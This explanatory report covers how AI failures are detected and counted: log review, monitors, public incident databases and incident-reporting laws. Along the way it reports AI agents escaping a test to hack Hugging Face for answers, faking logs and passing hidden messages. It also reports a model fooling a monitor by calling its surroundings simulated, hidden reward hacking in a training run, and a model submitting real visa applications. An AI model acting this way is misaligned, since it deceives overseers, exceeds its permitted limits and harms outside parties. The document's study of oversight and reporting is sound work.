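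The third search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-cybersecurity tests, training runs and the logs of AI agents working for other agents. An initial screen looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

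Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small test of sensitivity. A search that catches 47% of incidents would find four out of four about 5% of the time. The known incidents were also alike, since they all came from tests built by one outside company, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first stage would probably have missed harmful behaviour that didn't involve the internet.

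The search's second stage had to be automatic because no human team could have read every flagged transcript. If the seven known runs were the only real cases, then about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts was a real case.

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, designed mainly to detect sabotage, flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in what Anthropic considers the most worrying incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

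A developer who measured the monitor's sensitivity on Opus 4.7 and then relied on that figure when counting Mythos 5's failures could have undercounted them badly. But hiding the reasoning from the monitor wouldn't always help. In the third incident, which involved an internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

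### Fewer visible shortcuts in a Gemini training run

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also lose sensitivity because training changes what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

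According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end. A monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions, and no others, would catch 888 at the start and about 801 at the end. Its count would fall by about 10% while the true number rose by 26%. A monitor that searches for telltale words might show a much steeper fall. An analyst could recover the true trend by dividing each count by the monitor's sensitivity at the time (88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end). To measure that sensitivity, the analyst would need some way to find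 the shortcuts the model didn't mention.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the affected run. That run was small and wasn't part of any released model, and the 26% rise is inferred from indirect signs of reward hacking. The result still shows that the detected rate can fall because failures have become harder to detect, even while the failures themselves increase.

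Developers may not know in advance which models can hide their reasoning in this way. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### How much to review

Reading more of the logs is most justified when a single missed failure could do serious harm, as in the incidents at Anthropic, but it takes time and intrudes on users' privacy. A random 1% sample of the chatbot's logs exposes 100,000 conversations to staff for every failure they expect to find. Two-stage screening exposes about 10,000 and finds 90 failures. But screening may be more intrusive for the people it affects, because a detector for suicidal thoughts, for example, will mostly raise false alarms about other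 conversations on painful subjects.

An AI reviewer can check far more conversations than people can and leave fewer for people to see, but someone still has to measure its errors. Privacy is less of an obstacle in a developer's own tests and training runs. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of these transcripts without raising the objections that a similar search of customers' conversations would.

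False alarms also tire reviewers. In the example, reviewers read about 111 harmless conversations for each real failure, and someone who has dismissed a hundred flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. This problem, called alarm fatigue, can lead a developer to switch a detector off. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have blocked the first three incidents, but the company doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in the transcripts of those incidents. A developer can measure alarm fatigue by planting known failures among the flags and counting how many the reviewers confirm.

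Stratified sampling makes better use of limited reading time. The developer divides the logs into groups, or strata, reads a chosen number from each and weights the results by the size of the group. Suppose 100,000 of the chatbot's 10 million conversations concern a risky subject, and these contain 80 of the month's 100 failures. Staff have time to read 20,000 conversations. If they choose them at random from all the logs, they can expect to find 0.2 failures. If they read 10,000 risky conversations and 10,000 others, they can expect to find 8 failures in the risky group. Each of these counts as 10 because staff read a tenth of that group, so the estimate for the group is 80, with a typical error of about 28.

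Risk-weighted sampling applies importance sampling to logs. The developer uses a risk score to set each conversation's chance of selection individually, without sorting conversations into fixed groups, and counts each sampled failure as one divided by that chance. A failure in a conversation with a 0.1% chance of selection therefore counts as 1,000 failures.

Anthropic used stratified sampling to estimate how often its models justified reckless or dishonest acts during training by saying that the task was only simulated. It graded a sample of episodes (single attempts at a task) from each of several families of computer and website tasks, then weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. For Mythos 5, the estimated rate on these tasks fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. The rate across all training episodes was about 0.025%, so with a simple random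 sample, Anthropic would have had to grade many more episodes to find the same number of cases.

Both methods depend on the developer knowing where the risk lies. In the chatbot example, staff read only 10,000 of the 9.9 million ordinary conversations. If failures in that group increased tenfold, from 20 to 200, the sample would still contain none 82% of the time. By the rule of three, a sample of 10,000 with no failures is consistent with almost 3,000 failures in the group. Each failure in the sample represents 990 in the group, so finding one would raise the estimate for the whole month from about 80 to more than 1,000. The developer should then read more ordinary conversations before announcing a surge, since one failure could be a rare accident or the first sign of a problem that the risk scores miss.

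## Inclusion rules of AI incident databases

People outside a company can't search its logs, so they often use public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories, to find out how AI systems fail. Each database has an inclusion rule, the condition an event must meet to get an entry. A type of failure can become far more common without adding entries if the rule excludes it, no report of it reaches the database, or one entry covers many cases.

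### Three databases and their rules

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to do with it. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether a specific event took place, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts.

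The AI Incident Database (AIID) files a report that describes a danger but no event as an "issue", a separate type of record. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described a backlog of such reports that had built up in the review queue over two years. They call the AIID's definition of an incident "eventy" because a danger has to materialize before it counts.

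A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A dangerous robot movement counts if a worker stops it by cutting the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Dangerous movements could therefore become ten times as common without adding an entry, as long as the robot's own safeguard stopped each one. The AIID also normally leaves out other failures that could give early warning of worse ones, such as a chatbot's false answer that nobody relied on or a made-up legal citation that the lawyer caught before filing.

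The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automatic. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it takes clusters of news articles from a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the clusters into incidents (events that led to harm), hazards (events that plausibly could have) and unrelated events. If the articles in a cluster point to different labels, the cluster gets the most common one. The methodology puts the Monitor's output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

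The AIAAIC Repository covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". By September 2024 it had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, according to Agarwal and Nene's (2025) *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the repository with the AIID and submitted an incident to each to see how submission worked.

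| | AIID | OECD Monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | A specific event in which an AI system helped to cause alleged harm or a near miss | An event or series of events in which AI led to harm, directly or indirectly | A sudden event that becomes public and causes disruption, loss or a crisis |
| Dangers without harm | Separate "issues", apart from near misses | Separate "hazards" | Separate "issues" |
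| Who submits | Anyone | Nobody yet; software collects news | Anyone |
| Evidence | At least one adequate source, preferably free to read | News articles | Public information, which reviewers check before publication |
| Grouping | Editors attach all reports of an event to one incident | Software groups similar stories | Editors curate the entries by hand |

The rules also change. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the AIID's editors have developed their guidelines over years as technologies and harms changed. The latest version, from October 2026, applies to new and revised entries, and editors don't have to rework all the old ones. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries. A jump in entries around either date could come from these changes.

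### From a refused loan to a database entry

A single event can illustrate Mengesha and colleagues' six filters. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Suppose this model leads a lender to refuse a shopkeeper a loan.

Someone has to notice a harm before it can enter a database. A shopkeeper who is refused a loan sees the refusal but not that people with the same income in the next district got their loans. Databases therefore often miss harms that show up only when someone compares many cases, as well as harms the victims don't notice, such as some of the intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

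The next filter is attribution, because someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. The shopkeeper may blame the branch manager instead. This filter removes harms with several possible causes, such as a user's depression that gets worse over months of conversations with a chatbot.

A database can include an incident only if someone records it and the record survives. If a bank deletes a model's old scores when it replaces the model, nobody can reconstruct what happened. Harms in unregulated sectors are especially likely to leave no record.

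A database can't include even a well-documented harm until the record reaches someone who will report it. The bank's staff may find the pattern and keep quiet, and the shopkeeper may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Databases therefore miss harms that companies settle privately or governments keep secret.

Whether a database records an incident depends on how it finds reports. The AIID may miss an incident covered by a local newspaper, because most of its contributors submit incidents they happen to read about. The OECD Monitor is more likely to find it, provided the news platform it uses tags the story as being about AI.

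The last filter is scope. Suppose a study shows that the model refuses people in some postcodes twice as often as equally creditworthy people elsewhere. It takes statistics to reveal this kind of harm, but the AIID's rules class a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue" rather than an incident. Editors could accept an incident if a source identified the group of applicants who lost out.

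A crash in which a driverless taxi injures a cyclist gets into these databases much more easily. Witnesses see the crash, the car carries the company's name, its sensors record what happened, and reporters and regulators ask questions. The crash also clearly meets all three definitions of an incident.

Slow, diffuse harms are the least likely to be recorded because they are at a disadvantage at nearly every filter, and the losses multiply. If six filters each let through 90% of crashes, 53% of crashes would get an entry. If each let through 30% of unfair loan decisions, only about 7 in 10,000 would. A crash would be three times as likely as an unfair loan decision to pass any one filter, but more than 700 times as likely to end up in the database.

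### What one entry stands for

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were summaries of many cases.

The researchers added up the harms described in the entries and got 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase comes from two of the summaries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas.

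The number of entries therefore rose sixfold and the number of harms in them at least 5,000-fold, while the researchers separately estimated from usage data that bad responses rose only 1.7-fold. The AIID's current rules normally exclude totals without identifiable events and failures that occur only in tests. An editor who applied these rules strictly would keep only the six individual cases, which would halve the count for 2025 without any change in how chatbots behave.

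The number of entries can also stay the same while failures increase. Suppose newspapers report ten cases of a new kind of failure in its first year, each with one victim. Two years later, the failure is too familiar for a single case to make the news, and the papers run ten stories about lawsuits that cover 50 victims each. A database with one entry per story would add ten entries in each of those years, although documented victims had risen from 10 to 500.

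The AIID's treatment of repeated failures can have the same effect. A "variant" is a new event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harms. Editors may open a new incident if combining repeated events would hide important differences, which implies that they normally combine them. A known fault could then recur many times without increasing the number of incidents. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. Depending on the editor, these events could become one incident with variants or several incidents.

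The OECD Monitor, by contrast, tends to count the same incident more than once. It adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate event. A death, a lawsuit over it a year later and the settlement could therefore produce three entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the Monitor and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and summaries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. If each case were equally likely to fall in either year, there would still be a 31% chance that at least three of the four fell in 2025.

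### Who and what the databases over-represent

Agarwal and Nene found that the seven most frequent submitters had supplied more than 70% of the AIID's incidents by May 2024, counting the label "Anonymous" as one submitter. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AIID, found that most submitters had sent in only one report and that the most active were current or former editors.

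The AIID grew by about 30 incidents a month between May 2024 and March 2025, and by roughly 35 a month over the following year or so. Chatbot use grew much faster. Failures per conversation may have fallen, but entries would also arrive at a steady rate if the limit were how much news a few people have time to read.

The databases draw mostly on American and British sources. *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times* supplied the most reports to the AIID in Agarwal and Nene's data, and 47% of the AIAAIC's incidents concerned the United States alone, compared with 6% for China and 2% for India. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Whose Risks Count?* that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If a failure spreads from American users to Indian ones, much of the growth may never appear in the databases.

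Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and the AIAAIC, and 6,129 from the OECD Monitor. The Monitor had listed 9,218 incidents earlier in the year, which suggests that a third or more of its entries were duplicates, overlapped with the other databases or failed the researchers' test for harm involving AI.

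About 43% of the merged incidents involved malicious use, such as scams, and only 13% fell under system safety and failures. The total could therefore rise because criminals are using AI more, even if the systems have become more reliable. The dates can also mislead, because the date in the database is often long after the harm began. Where the researchers knew both dates, the gap was typically 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was at least 485 days.

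The databases also contain entries that arguably aren't AI incidents, because no AI system's behaviour caused the problem. Agarwal and Nene point to AIAAIC entries about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one.

Classifying incidents is hard even when the question is precise. Mengesha and colleagues asked panels to judge whether AIID entries matched a defined type of incident. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human raters averaged 0.56 for injuries from driverless cars and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. These figures are rough because each topic had only three or four raters, but they suggest that replacing an editor could change the number of incidents counted.

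The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the Monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This avoids treating the raw total as a measure of harm, but a theme's share can fall even as its number of reports rises. If reports on one theme double while the total triples, that theme's share falls by a third.

### Estimating missing incidents by capture–recapture

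Capture–recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it with patient lists, and the same calculation works for incident databases.

Suppose database A has 200 incidents of a certain kind, database B has 150, and 60 are in both. A therefore contains 40% of B's incidents (60 / 150). If A also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 500 (200 / 0.4). The two databases together contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 are missing from both.

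If two databases have *a* and *b* incidents and share *m*, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. In this example, chance would typically change the overlap by about 5, so the estimate would typically fall between about 460 and 545.

The method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD Monitor probably share many of their sources, which would break this assumption. The AIAAIC has a more direct connection to the AIID, because it submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AIID by May 2024.

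Suppose there were 2,000 incidents, but only 500 reached the news. Database A independently picks up 40% of those 500 and database B picks up 30%. They again have 200 and 150 incidents, with an expected overlap of 60, so the estimated total is again 500. If both had drawn the same number of incidents evenly from all 2,000, they would have shared only about 15. Relying on the same news coverage makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the calculation misses the 1,500 incidents that neither database could have found.

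The problem gets worse if failures grow faster than news coverage. If the true number triples to 6,000 and newspapers still cover 500, the estimate stays at 500. Large stories that both databases are especially likely to include would lower the estimate further. With 100 shared incidents instead of 60, it would be 300.

Missed matches cause the opposite error. If analysts recognise only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 500 to 750. Analysts can easily miss a match when one database gives an exact date and another gives only a month or a year, as the AIAAIC does. In their instructions for removing duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues say to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident. This rule is sensible for building a collection but would inflate a capture–recapture estimate.

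A better second list would draw on sources other than the news. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the Monitor. If the OECD labels entries by source, analysts could compare these records with the news reports, although harms that never reach the press, a court or a regulator would still be missing.

### The case for narrow rules

Narrow rules have practical advantages. Anyone can open the sources behind an AIID entry and check what they support. Entries about specific events are easier to compare than a mixture of accidents, warnings and complaints. Narrow rules also save editors' limited time. Atherton and McGregor warn against a threshold so low that every software defect becomes an incident. A broad, automatic collection can also need a lot of cleaning, as with the OECD Monitor's 77 entries, which were reduced to three individual cases.

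How narrow a database's inclusion rules should be depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, lists uses that include preventing repeated failures, discovering new risks and estimating risks for insurance. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat may learn more from one well-documented case than from a hundred vague ones. An insurer needs to know how often failures happen, but the AIID's rules exclude or combine much of that evidence, including small failures, repeats and near misses stopped by a safeguard. *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends collecting data on small, frequent problems as well as rare, severe ones.

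Difficulty of verification is a weaker reason to exclude totals that come from a named source. The AIID already records public allegations without determining whether they are true, so it could also record a company's figure for how many users a problem affected. Putting that figure in a separate field would keep people from adding it to the individual cases.

A database can keep its narrow definition of an incident and still be more useful for studying trends. Editors could give the number of documented events for each entry, count variants and issues alongside incidents, and record which version of the rules they applied. If they don't have time to process every report of a minor failure, they could process a random sample, as developers do with logs.

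## Severity thresholds in incident-reporting laws

Laws that require developers to report AI incidents usually cover only severe ones. Suppose an AI system causes 100 unwanted events a month and one in 1,000 is severe enough to report. The government can expect 0.1 reports a month, or about one every ten months. If the system starts causing 800 events a month, the expected number of reports rises only to 0.8, and any given month still has a 45% chance of passing with no report.

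Statisticians call this thinning. If the number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each event independently has a probability *s* of being severe, the number of severe events follows a Poisson distribution with mean *s*λ. The chance of a month with no report is therefore e^(−*s*λ). A lower severity threshold makes *s* larger and growth much easier to see:

| Share of events that developers must report | Expected reports at 100 events a month | Expected reports at 800 events a month | Chance of no report in a month with 800 events |
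|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 80 | Practically zero |

Slower growth can go unnoticed for years. If the system causes 100 events a month in one year and 200 a month in the next, the expected number of reports rises from 1.2 to 2.4 a year, but the second year still has a 36% chance of bringing no more reports than the first.

The number of reports also depends on the share of events that are severe. If events become eight times as common but better safeguards mean that only one in 8,000 is severe, the expected number of reports stays at 0.1 a month. People are no worse off for now, but the system fails more often and their safety depends on the safeguards continuing to work.

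### What developers must report in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws about frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". They define these as any of the following:

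- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

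A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

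Because the limit applies to a "single incident," it can exclude failures whose harm is spread across many incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, no one incident would pass the limit of 50 people, and encouraging suicide isn't clearly one of the listed kinds of conduct. Developers may therefore not have to report any such failures, even if they became a thousand times more common.

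| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
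| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. Illinois's law goes further by requiring independent audits, but these don't begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

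The deadlines limit how long a developer can wait to report an incident it knows about, but not how long it can take to notice one. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company detected this only in late September. Even if the tip had been severe enough to report in California, the 15-day deadline would not have started until late September.

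A report needs to include little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. None of the three laws requires reports to state how much the system was used, so even a long series of reports would not be enough to calculate a failure rate. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the yearly summaries contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

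California's threshold was once lower. Late changes to the bill, SB 53, narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The bill's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which covers a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. A developer doesn't have to report such a theft unless it meets another part of the narrower definition used for reporting.

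The 10^26 computing threshold excludes incidents involving models below it, however severe those incidents are. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that computing power is a poor measure of the risk from AI agents, and that an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used would be better criteria. They also point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe what happens after release. If harmful incidents shifted from large commercial models to small open ones, the number of required reports could fall while the number of incidents rose.

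### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can be enough to make an incident reportable. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

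Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office can now enforce it, a power that began on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

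The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives August 2026 as the starting date. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 can therefore have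 little practical effect before December 2027, but the duty to report under Article 55 already applies.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, had left a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

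California decided that OpenAI didn't have to report this incident. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the incident with each part of the state definition. Nobody died or was physically injured, and no catastrophe occurred, so only the clause about deceptive models could apply. That clause applies only if an incident meets all of its several conditions.

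One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that this condition was met. Another condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This is arguably met too, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on set tasks and apparently hadn't designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

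The hardest condition is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the limited financial damage falls far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A supporter of reporting could reply that the law lists evading a developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe, and that these agents did evade it. Both readings are reasonable, and a developer has an incentive to choose the one that doesn't require a report. Arnold and Llerena also object that the law requires a report only if an incident involved deception or increased risk, when a government often needs the report to find that out.

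About 700 agents took part in the attack, Mission Local reports. Even if the attack had qualified for reporting, it would probably have counted as a single incident. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but gave the outside investigators access only to the period from June 26 to July 13 and had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards worked. Their report therefore can't show how the problem developed in the weeks before June 26.

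More incidents came to light later in 2026. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes both cases and concludes that no such breakout has clearly met the state laws' threshold. These incidents could have become ten times as frequent without developers having to report any of them to California. The disclosures alone don't prove that the failure rate rose, because developers also began looking harder for incidents after July. Anthropic, for example, searched its old transcripts.

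OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but legal writers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or comparable harm. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the incident, but that future ones may fall outside the Act.

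The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing Euronews reporting, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. OpenAI filed no formal report for a later incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If a developer reports one unclear case but not the next, an official count will partly measure how the developer interprets the law.

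Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's required yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers and doesn't mention the definition of a critical safety incident. The RAISE Act is more flexible, since it lets New York's new office consider additional reporting requirements. OpenAI has called for strengthening SB 53.

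### How a new threshold can break a data series

Any change to a reporting threshold, even a sensible one, can make old and new counts impossible to compare. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, changed the reporting threshold in its Standing General Order in 2025. The order, first issued in June 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed at the same time, was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

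NHTSA originally required companies to report severe crashes within a day and update the report after ten days. For driverless cars, companies also had to report less severe crashes monthly. From June 2025, NHTSA allowed five days for severe crashes and stopped requiring reports of minor crashes that damage only property if the expected damage was below $1,000. For driver-assistance systems, a crash no longer had to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away. NHTSA wanted to cut unnecessary paperwork, and the five-day deadline also gives companies time to check their facts.

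Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 100 crashes a month, 30 of which cause less than $1,000 in damage and nothing worse. Under the old rule, its operator files 100 reports. The rule then changes to exempt these minor crashes, while total crashes rise by 40% to 140, with the same mix of severity. The operator now files 98 reports. Someone who plots the reports without knowing about the new rule will see an almost flat line. If crashes had stayed at 100, the chart would have shown a 30% drop.

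An analyst can make the series consistent by applying the new threshold to the old reports, if those reports describe the damage in enough detail. Otherwise, the regulator would have to collect reports under both rules for a few months to measure the difference. The same problem will arise with AI incidents if California lowers its threshold, because the number of reports will rise even if models behave as before. Legislators should expect this jump and record when each definition took effect, but the jump isn't a good reason to keep a threshold that captures almost nothing.

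### Reporting near misses

In September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommended seven changes to the American and European rules. The most important for detecting growing failure rates would require developers to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Another would cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The other five are independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules about which data to preserve, protection for developers that report early, and checks that developers fix what went wrong.

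Near misses reveal more about trends than severe harms do because there are more of them. Suppose one event in 1,000 causes severe harm and one in ten comes close. If events grow from 100 to 800 a month, the expected number of near-miss reports rises from 10 to 80, while the expected number of severe harms rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Severe harm also depends partly on luck. An agent that escapes a test may reach a website with test answers or a hospital's computers. The developer's controls failed in the same way in both cases, but a threshold based on harm counts only the second.

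The US government has begun to collect such reports voluntarily from developers. In October 2026, three federal agencies published guidance for developers that train and test advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. This counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

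Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them. The incident would be far below the threshold in any of the three states, but it looks much like a control incident under the federal guidance.

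Critics have several reasons to doubt that mandatory near-miss reporting would work. One is that a government office that receives thousands of reports may miss the few that matter. The number of reports depends heavily on how the law defines a near miss. If each of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts that OpenAI disclosed in March became a report that took an hour to read, one person would need about six months to read them all. A well-funded agency could manage that, but if every blocked action or failed command had to be reported, there could be thousands of times as many reports.

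Many near misses would also be trivial, and "reasonably foreseeable" risk is a matter of judgement. A cautious company might report 500 cases while a less cautious one with the same failure rate reports five. Examples of what counts would narrow this gap, as would limiting the reporting duty to events that a developer can identify objectively, such as an agent gaining internet access during a test meant to be offline.

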